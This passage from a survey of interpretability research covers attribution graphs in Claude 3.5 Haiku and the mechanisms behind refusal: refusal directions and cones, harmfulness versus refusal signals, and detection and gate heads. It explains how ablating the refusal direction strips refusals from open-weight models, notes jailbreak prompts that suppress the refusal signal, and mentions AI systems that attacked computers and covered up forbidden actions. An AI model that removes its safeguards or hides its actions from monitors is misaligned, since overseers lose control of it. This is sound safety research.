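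The researchers computed the graph back from "Austin" and labelled its features by looking at texts that activated them. They then manually grouped features with similar roles. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote saying a capital. Both groups feed a third, which promotes saying "Austin". The model thus appears to infer the state first and combine it with the request for a capital. The graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", so both explanations are partly right.

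This is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on that model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

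The researchers tested the intermediate step more directly by swapping features. They took the California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer. Some swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, but they needed stronger interventions.

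These output changes are the best evidence in the study. The changes in other features are harder to interpret, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some effects before that layer agree with the graph. The researchers also usually intervened on whole groups of features and chose the layer with the largest effect. To suppress features, they set them to negative multiples of their normal values, which are outside the range that ordinary text produces.

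Arithmetic permits a stricter test of the labels, because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For "36+59", Haiku has one set of features for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. It needs intermediate features because no feature can detect a sum directly from the two numbers. If $h(a, b)$ is a feature's input for $a + b$, and each number contributes separately, then

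$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

A feature that is active for both $1+4$ and $2+3$ must therefore also be active for $1+3$ or $2+4$, which don't equal 5. The model instead uses features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, and these activate features for sums ending in 5. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

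Broader tests in the 18-layer model gave mixed results. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of removing the first. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged considerably over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their published cases from those successes.

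### Why a head attends where it does

Fixing the attention patterns makes the edges linear, but it leaves out the QK half of every head, which hides how induction works. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. The graph doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. The older method of reading weights could show this in a two-layer model.

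Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing half in July 2025. Before softmax, an attention score is a product of the residual streams at two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for each pair:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{f,\,g} z_f\, z_g\; d_f^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_g \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

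Feature $f$ is active at the position that attends, and $g$ at the position it attends to. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers rank them by size and inspect the largest.

Researchers also need to know which heads carry each edge, and this is impractical with transcoders. In GPT-2 small, information can pass through one of 12 heads or bypass them at each layer, so two features four layers apart have more than 28,000 possible sequences of heads between them. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. An edge can then pass through several heads in the same layer, but not through a sequence of heads in different layers. However, the effects of MLPs are no longer linear with this method, and keeping them linear was the main reason for using transcoders.

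On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copied the name responded to features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had moved information from "Aunt" to "Sally", mainly because features for first names at "Sally" matched features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr". When the researchers prevented the copying heads from matching the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

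The circuit has the same two stages as in the small models, but both stages match partly by meaning, as Olsson and colleagues had suggested for large models. Changing the answer required intervening on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention of the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough. This suggests that other heads normally compensate, as in the self-repair found in the name task.

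The method also clarified how the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph only traced the answer "B" to the earlier "B". The new one showed that heads attend to options carrying a "correct answer" feature, and interventions on that feature supported this. The method still only partly explains how a head divides its attention, because that also depends on the scores of the other positions, which the researchers have but must look through by hand.

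Another gap is that the graph includes only active features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that these "can't answer" features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method works when a researcher already suspects which comparison matters.

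### The right output by the wrong mechanism

A transcoder can also reproduce an MLP's output by a different mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on varied data learned almost exactly these features. Olah then set 5% of the training inputs to the same point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, and the transcoder developed a feature specifically for $p$, which the original network does not have. Memorising $p$ lowers the sparsity penalty because it takes one active feature instead of the three needed to represent $p$ faithfully.

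The two mechanisms agree at $p$ but respond differently to changes in the input. Suppose the only active feature is the new one, which adds $p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ to the output. It gives the right answer at $p = (1, 1, 1)$. If the first input falls to 0.9, the original network outputs $(0.9, 1, 1)$, but the transcoder outputs $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$.

Olah proposes training the transcoder to match these responses as well as the outputs, by penalising differences between the two Jacobians, the matrices that describe how each output changes with each input. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doesn't expect an exact match to be desirable in real models, because superposition adds many small responses that aren't part of the mechanism.

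*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* also describes a small logical network in which cross-layer transcoders replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of single steps. Suppose layer 1 checks whether A and B are both true, and layer 2 combines the result with C. A faithful transcoder needs two active features when all three are true. A cross-layer transcoder can use one feature in layer 1 that detects all three and writes both layers' outputs. This is sparser but hides the intermediate step.

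The chain of Copenhagen features that disappeared may be a real case of this, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. In the Dallas example, the same tendency would hide the Texas step, not create a false one, so it doesn't weaken the evidence for that step. But it makes the shortcut from Dallas to Austin less certain, because a direct edge could represent steps the transcoder merged.

### Replications and the return to neurons

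Several groups have built their own versions of the method, and Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring features, reports that they reproduced many of the original findings. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is especially useful because it compares the features with a known mechanism. It uses the later-year task, with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found MLP neurons in GPT-2 small that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

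Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. It had an average of 79 active features per token and matched 59% of the model's tokens. Many of the influential features were active just before larger numbers in a text, which fits the task. But when the researchers varied the starting year, the most influential feature for "18" promoted roughly the same years each time, and it promoted 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another feature affected the answer only when the starting year was between 6 and 14.

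A combination of such features might still compute "greater than", and Goodfire chose them from a graph for a single prompt. The result shows that the method finds relevant features without prior knowledge of the mechanism, but not that those features divide up the computation as the neurons do.

A model's own neurons avoid the problem of unfaithful replacements, since they are the units it computes with. Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoder features more interpretable than neurons, but Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that better tools and newer models have changed this. A preliminary audit of Qwen3 32B attributed about 90% of neuron responses to one main job each, sometimes with small related offshoots, and found 2 to 4% not yet understood. Cammarata says these figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job, and presents the argument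 as a working hypothesis.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Steering open models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, but neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results make neurons more credible as units, but being able to read individual neurons doesn't make a circuit readable, and a behaviour may still involve thousands of neurons.

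### Why Anthropic no longer puts complete explanations first

Anthropic's interpretability team had aimed to break models into understandable parts and explain their behaviour by how those parts interact. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had shifted its focus to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving easier.

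The other reasons concern what safety work now needs. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may miss more problems. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was representing when it did these things, and even a partial answer can help.

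Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress directly. Neither decision shows that complete explanations are impossible. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though its team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

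## The refusal direction

A direction can control a behaviour even when nobody has traced the circuit around it. The best-known case is refusal in chat models, which companies train to follow most instructions but decline harmful ones. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

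Chat models receive each request in a fixed template, which puts a few tokens between the request and the answer. At these tokens, the model has processed the whole request but hasn't begun to reply. Arditi and colleagues recorded the residual stream there for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, calculated differences between the two sets' means, and kept one of the resulting vectors for each model.

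"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested the refusal direction by removing it from the models' activations (directional ablation) and by adding it to them (steering). Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and removing the direction sharply reduced these refusals. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga could strain the body. Refusal in open-weight models is therefore fragile, since anyone with the weights can change the activations.

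General damage to the models doesn't explain the loss of refusals. In the largest model of each family, removing the direction changed scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some TruthfulQA questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

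### What "mediated by a single direction" means

Arditi and colleagues claim that each model has a direction $r$ such that removing the activations' component along $r$ stops most refusals of harmful requests, and adding $r$ causes refusals of harmless ones. They call this direction necessary and sufficient for refusal, but describe their work as more of an "existence proof" than a careful study of how to extract the direction. They don't rule out other directions with the same effects. Their claim also doesn't imply that a single component computes refusal, because many heads and MLPs can write along one direction.

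More than one direction can be necessary for refusal. If a refusal needs two signals, removing either one stops it, so finding a second direction whose removal stops refusals is compatible with the original result.

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Their harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so the difference in means may also include topic and style. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, tested how much this matters by building pairs of requests from one template and changing only the phrase that should prompt a refusal. In Qwen3 4B, directions from these pairs affected refusal more than vectors of the same length from separately collected datasets, so part of the latter vectors probably represents something other than refusal.

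### Refusal cones

The first serious challenge to the word "single" came from Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. Instead of averaging activations, they trained vectors for their effect on refusal, and looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction works. These regions are cones. Given orthogonal unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_n$, the cone contains every non-zero vector of the form

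$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

With $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. It includes $(0.6, 0.8)$ but not $(0.6, -0.8)$. The coefficients can't be negative because adding $-b_1$ should make refusal less likely.

Adding more of any direction in a refusal cone must make refusal more likely, and removing it must stop refusals of harmful requests without much changing the answers to harmless ones. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions had only weak effects, especially in smaller models, so the maximum of five depends partly on how strong an effect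 one requires.

A cone doesn't imply that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a model refuses whenever $x_1 + x_2$ is greater than 3, harmful requests give the activation $(2, 2)$ and harmless ones give $(0, 0)$. Removing the component along $(1, 0)$ from the harmful activation leaves $(0, 2)$, and the model no longer refuses. For any unit vector $(u_1, u_2)$ in the cone, the sum that remains after removing it is

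$$4 - 2(u_1 + u_2)^2$$

which always lies between 0 and 2. Adding four times any of these vectors to the harmless activation gives a sum of at least 4, so the model refuses. The whole two-dimensional cone passes both tests, although the model has only one rule.

Orthogonal directions may not be separate mechanisms either. For example, an early layer could write a signal along $(1, 0)$, and a later MLP could read this signal and write a copy along $(0, 1)$, which determines the output. The two directions have a dot product of zero, but they are two steps of one mechanism, so removing the first prevents the model from writing the second. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this kind of dependence in real models. They trained a refusal direction to be orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction and found that removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

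They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Let $x^{l}$ be the activation at layer $l$ in a normal run, and $x^{l}_{-p}$ the activation in a run with direction $p$ removed. Directions $p$ and $q$ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

$$\cos(x^{l}_{-p},\, q) = \cos(x^{l},\, q) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \cos(x^{l}_{-q},\, p) = \cos(x^{l},\, p)$$

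Removing one direction must leave the other as strongly represented as before. Wollschläger and colleagues penalised departures from this condition during training and found several directions that nearly satisfied it, both with each other and with the difference-in-means direction. Each still affected refusal, though the effect weakened as they added more directions. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one. They concluded that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

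That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. In the example with one rule, removing $x_1$ leaves $x_2$ at 2, so neither coordinate acts through the other. In a stream with many other coordinates, the cosines would barely change, and the two directions would count as independent even though they feed the same decision. Removing both would also lower the sum more than removing one. Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that they trained all the directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

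A vector trained to produce an effect can also do so through a dormant pathway, as Makelov and colleagues showed for the name task. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this problem by constructing input text that reduced the model's representation of one of their independent directions. Input text can therefore affect that representation, but because this text was optimised to do so, the result doesn't show that the model uses the direction when processing ordinary requests.

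### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, that need abilities they lack, or that treat them as human. In February 2026, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, including refusals of these requests and of several kinds of harmful request. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between pairs of directions were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, and the directions for safety and content policy were closer to each other than to the rest.

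All 11 directions had much the same effect when added. As the strength increased, the models refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the wording they produced. The direction from requests that treat the model as human made the model stress that it was an AI, while the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar effect on vocabulary in the same model, using components of the refusal direction that align with particular categories.

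The steering was strong enough to make Gemma refuse almost everything, so the similar refusal rates are less striking than they seem. Every direction produced refusals on at least 92% of the harmful requests and 93% of the harmless ones, which left little room for differences. In Qwen 7B, the direction for incomplete requests produced lower refusal rates than the others, at 50% for harmful requests and 47% for harmless ones.

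Removing the directions gave much more varied results. On a shared set of harmful requests that Qwen normally refused, removing one category's direction stopped between 1% and 74% of the refusals, depending on the category. A direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 categories had a broad effect in all three models tested. Joad and colleagues attribute this pattern to a core of features shared by all kinds of refusal, plus features specific to each category.

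A three-dimensional example shows how directions could act alike when added but not when removed. Let the first coordinate be the shared core, and let the other two belong to two categories:

$$r_1 = (0.71,\ 0.71,\ 0), \qquad r_2 = (0.71,\ 0,\ 0.71)$$

Their cosine similarity is 0.5. Adding either one raises the core by the same amount, so both cause refusal, while the rest of each direction can change the refusal's wording. If a request from the second category gives the activation $(1, 0, 1)$, removing $r_2$ leaves $(0, 0, 0)$, but removing $r_1$ leaves $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$, with half of the core intact. Whether the model still refuses depends on how much of the core is required to trigger refusal.

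Joad and colleagues looked for the core with sparse autoencoders in Gemma and Llama. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on correctly refused requests than on harmless requests the model answered. A small group of features ranked highly across categories, and a larger group ranked highly in only one or a few. Steering with the average direction of each category's top ten features also caused refusals, while steering with random features had much weaker effects. Most of the shared features had labels such as "harmful requests" or "prohibited content". Some had different labels in different categories, so they may not represent the same thing each time.

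The cosines are poor evidence for a core. Joad and colleagues subtracted the same average over harmless requests for ten of the 11 directions, which alone makes those directions similar. For example, if two categories have means $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ and the harmless requests have mean $(0, 0, 1)$, the differences are $(1, 0, -1)$ and $(0, 1, -1)$. Their cosine is 0.5, even though the category means are orthogonal. The results from adding and removing directions, and the shared features, support the account better.

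Harmless requests that models wrongly refuse may be more varied still. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that capturing 80% of the variance in activations took substantially more dimensions for these requests than for refused harmful requests. The average direction for the wrongly refused requests aligned only partly with the general refusal direction. However, a wider range of topics would also spread the activations over more dimensions, so the variance doesn't show how many of those dimensions affect refusal.

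### Judging a request harmful and deciding to refuse it

The original direction might represent harm, in which case the model refuses because it recognises harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this interpretation on harmful requests that models accept and harmless ones that they refuse. In these cases, a model's judgement of harm should conflict with its decision about whether to refuse.

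Zhao and colleagues compared activations at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last template token before the answer. At each position, they formed one cluster from harmful requests the model refused and another from harmless requests it accepted. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes (accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones) were closer to. The table shows the general tendency they found.

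| Request | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations grouped by harmfulness at the end of the request and by the model's behaviour just before the answer. Differences in means at these two positions gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, whose cosine similarity was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Arditi and colleagues had used the later tokens, so their direction probably represents the decision to refuse more than the judgement that a request is harmful.

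Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone couldn't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and had it answer "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. For a request about making a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it unchanged.

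The unchanged "No" is weak evidence by itself, because a direction that promotes refusal words would favour "No" whatever the model had concluded about the cake. In comments on the LessWrong post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader questioned whether such an answer counts as refusal, since the model has answered the question. The researchers accepted that the direction may act at a shallow level, eliciting refusal words instead of representing a decision to decline. The test still separates the two directions, because they push the answer to the same question in opposite ways.

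A later replication, Reblitz-Richardson's *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), was only partly successful. Adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of answers to a similar question in Qwen 2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B it first reversed 23%, but in a repeat that matched the size of the change to that of random directions, it reversed none and pushed answers towards "safe". The causal evidence for a separate judgement of harm is therefore stronger in Qwen than in Llama.

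Reblitz-Richardson also tested what information the refusal decision uses. The experiment used 42 pairs of similar requests that led OLMo 3 7B to opposite moral judgements, and copied parts of the activations from one request in each pair to the other. Copying 16 directions related to morality reproduced 66% of the effect that copying the full activations had on moral judgement, but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, so the wider set of moral directions gave no improvement. With so few pairs, the gap between judgement and refusal is uncertain. A similar test in Llama 3.1 8B found large effects on both, which suggests that different models base refusal on different information.

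The two kinds of information also develop at different stages of training in OLMo. Its moral directions had formed by the end of pretraining, and later training rotated them once. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the direction calculated the same way in the pretrained model, so most of it appears to have formed during post-training.

If a model represents harm and refusal separately, it can recognise a harmful request and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues found that some prompts designed to get past refusal lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. They used the harmfulness signal to detect such prompts. As another defence, *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes models so that the two directions depend on each other.

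### Refusing for lack of knowledge

A model can also decline because it doesn't know the answer. The two kinds of refusal often sound alike, but comparing them is difficult because the questions usually differ in subject and style. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) compared them using 213 sets of four similar questions. In each set, one question asked about something fictional or unknowable, one asked for something sensitive, and the other two were versions of these that the model should answer. For example, a set might ask how to find the phone number of an invented person and of a real private individual.

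Son and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and a version of each that they had trained on both knowledge and safety refusals. For each kind of refusal, they computed a direction as the difference in means between refused questions and answerable versions of the same questions. The cosine between the two directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest. This is better evidence of a shared component than the cosines among the 11 directions, because the two calculations didn't subtract the same average.

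They also split each direction into a part along the line midway between the two and a part at right angles to it. The shared parts had lengths of 0.92 to 0.95, and the specific parts 0.32 to 0.39. These figures add nothing to the cosine $c$, since for any two unit vectors the lengths are

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + c}{2}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{1 - c}{2}}$$

Even two orthogonal directions would have shared parts of length 0.71.

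Probes gave less symmetrical results. A probe trained on safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals depend more on the shared component. The parts specific to each type separated most clearly in the last layers. There the shared direction promoted words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two types distinguished words about availability from words about law and privacy.

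They summarise this as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and then selects a reason. The order of the signals fits this account but doesn't establish it. The probes already differed in the early layers, so the model may contain information about the reason well before the final layers convert it into words.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, tested the relation between abstention and refusal by intervening on the model. They found a direction common to unanswerable questions with missing information, no solution or false premises. They then asked Llama 3.1 8B who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. The model responded that there was no record of such a person when they added this direction. It responded that it couldn't provide the information when they added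 the safety-refusal direction instead.

Subtracting the new direction, which was derived entirely from harmless questions, also weakened refusals of harmful requests in all three models. The effect remained after Lim and colleagues removed the direction's overlap with the safety-refusal direction, though it was smaller in two models. Itai and colleagues found similar cross-effects among ambiguous questions, questions beyond the model's knowledge and harmful requests.

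### One decision or several

These findings contradict the idea that refusal has only one direction, but they are consistent with what Arditi and colleagues measured. A model can have one direction whose removal stops most refusals and also have other directions with similar effects. Full redundancy, as in the OR example, would contradict the original result, but refusals of harmful requests don't seem to be fully redundant in the models Arditi and colleagues tested.

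The original result should be stated more narrowly. It concerns refusals of harmful requests. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from such requests, their models still refused about 30% to 50% of previously refused requests of several other kinds. The result may also apply less well to models that reason before answering, because their decision can change while they reason. In a small test of GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson began the model's reasoning about each of seven harmless requests with an argument that the request was harmful. The model refused all seven, so its decision wasn't settled when the request ended.

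Most plausibly, several partly separate signals, including harmfulness and lack of knowledge, feed a largely shared decision to decline. To test this, researchers could take two refusal directions, $p$ and $q$, remove $p$ early in the network, and then restore the component along $q$ to its normal value for the same request. If the refusal returned, $p$ must have acted through $q$; otherwise, $p$ must have another route to the output. Wollschläger and colleagues did the first half of this test when they measured how removing one direction changed another.

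A second experiment could distinguish a shared decision from separate ones. Researchers would vary $p$ and $q$ together, within the range that real requests produce, and measure how strongly the model favours refusing. If the model adds both signals into one decision, a gain in $q$ should offset a small loss in $p$ at about the same rate for every kind of request. If it has separate mechanisms, that rate should differ between kinds of request, and for some kinds no increase in $q$ should make up for losing $p$. The experiment would need matched requests like those of Son and colleagues, because otherwise a difference in topic could look like a difference in mechanism.

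## The heads and MLPs that produce refusal

Researchers can use the refusal direction to change whether a model refuses, but it doesn't explain how the model gets from a request to the first word of a refusal. Explaining this requires finding the components that recognise harm and the ones that then produce the refusal. Researchers have traced this process through features in one Claude model and through heads and MLPs in open models.

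### A refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. Lindsey and colleagues computed an attribution graph for the "I" at the start of the answer, since Haiku's refusals usually begin with "I apologize".

In the graph, features for the two chemicals and for cleaning activate features for the dangers of mixing them. These danger features activate features for harmful requests, which activate features for an assistant refusing. The refusal features then promote "I". Features for human-assistant conversations also contribute. Features for warning the user are normally weak because the assistant and refusal features suppress them. The researchers tested this account by suppressing one group of features at a time.

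| Suppressed features | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing the chemicals | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful requests | Something closer to a public safety notice |
| Human and assistant | An immediate warning instead of a refusal |

In the last two cases, the model still had the information that the mixture is dangerous but no longer gave its default refusal. Representing a danger and refusing to help are therefore partly separate steps. As in the Dallas example, the interventions pushed features outside their normal range, so the results are better evidence for the order of the steps than for how much each one normally matters.

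Lindsey and colleagues traced 200 varied harmful requests and examined how features connected across them. Features for particular harms, such as blackmail or assassination, fed features that respond to many kinds of harmful request. The specific features were mostly active on ordinary text, while the general ones were active mainly in conversations with an assistant. Feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that a model learns about many separate harms in pretraining, and that later training connects them to a general response. The scarcity of refusal features in those dictionaries is weak evidence for this, because a dictionary can't learn a feature that its training texts rarely activate.

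The graph also omits part of the mechanism because it holds attention patterns fixed. In one conversation, Haiku wrote the name of a weapon without refusing. Strongly activating a feature for making that weapon caused a refusal, but only when the researchers let the attention patterns change. Explaining how information about harm reaches the answer therefore requires studying the attention heads.

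### Detection heads, safety neurons and refusal heads

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, looked for heads that notice harmful words. They used pairs of requests that differ in one word, such as how to make a "bomb" or a "model" from everyday items. If $A_h(t)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to the changed word $t$ from the end of the request, the head's detection score is

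$$D_h = \mathbb{E}\big[A_h^{\text{harmful}}(t) - A_h^{\text{neutral}}(t)\big]$$

A head that gives 0.30 of its attention to "bomb" and 0.05 to "model" scores 0.25 on that pair. The highest-scoring heads are the detection heads.

The researchers subtracted the average residual stream during helpful answers from the average during refusals, and defined refusal heads as those whose output during the answer had the largest projection onto this difference. They selected MLP neurons in the same way and called them safety neurons. An MLP neuron receives input only from its own position, so any information it has about a harmful word in the request must have reached that position through attention.

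To test whether detection heads influence refusal heads, Chu and colleagues swapped the detection heads' outputs between the harmful and neutral requests in each pair. They then measured how much of the normal gap between the refusal heads' contributions on the two requests was closed by the swap. For example, if the refusal heads contribute 10 on harmful requests and 2 on neutral ones, lowering the 10 to 7.6 closes 30% of the gap.

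| Model | Neutral output put into harmful run | Harmful output put into neutral run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |

The effect appeared in both directions in all six models except Llama 3, whose gap was also much smaller to begin with. In every model, inserting the harmful signal had a larger effect than removing it. We would expect this if other components also carry the signal, as in the OR example. The detection heads could then activate the refusal heads without being the only source of the signal.

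Ablating detection heads or safety neurons also weakened the refusal heads, while ablating random components had little effect. Ablating the safety neurons had the larger effect, which Chu and colleagues take as evidence that these neurons mediate between the two kinds of head. But the comparison is uneven, because they chose neurons that write along the refusal direction and chose detection heads only by where they attend. A direct test of mediation would change the detection heads' output while holding the neurons at their normal values.

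### A gate head and its amplifiers

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) looked for a single head that starts this process. The study covers refusals of harmful requests and the handling of politically sensitive subjects. In one pair of prompts, the first asks what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the second asks the same about the Berlin Wall.

For each pair, Frank took the start of the model's answer to the control prompt and measured its loss after each prompt. Let $\ell(s)$ be the loss after the sensitive prompt and $\ell(c)$ the loss after the control. Replacing head $h$'s activation with the one from the other prompt gives two scores:

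$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}$$

If the losses are 3 and 1, and replacing the head lowers the loss of 3 to 2.9, its necessity is 5%. Frank calls a head a gate if it scores above zero on both measures and later heads depend on it. The later heads that strengthen the push towards refusal are amplifiers. The last column of the table counts the later heads whose direct contribution to refusal fell when Frank ablated the gate.

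| Model | Gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 17.17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13.7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

Direct logit attribution would have missed the gate in Qwen, head 17.17, because it acts mainly through other heads. It contributes less than 1% of the direct push towards refusal and ranks 292nd of the model's 1,152 heads. It attends to the sensitive word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on the controls, which fits its indirect role. The amplifiers mostly attend to formatting and position tokens, so they probably respond to information that earlier components have gathered.

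The effects are small but not just noise. When Frank randomly reversed the signs of the pairs' scores 10,000 times, no result was as strong as head 17.17's. In a smaller test on 20 pairs, ablating the gate suppressed the later heads by 10.5% on average. Ablating each of ten random heads at similar depths suppressed them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most, so the gate stands out only moderately.

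The account has other weaknesses. Frank exchanged the activations of only ten candidate heads in Qwen, so a stronger gate could exist elsewhere. In Phi-4-mini, ablating the gate increased the contribution of head 16.13, which Frank describes as the top amplifier. Qwen refused only 9 of the 120 political prompts and gave factual, evasive or slanted answers to most of the others. Head 17.17 may therefore help route sensitive subjects to several kinds of response, including refusal.

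### Late MLPs and the effect of training

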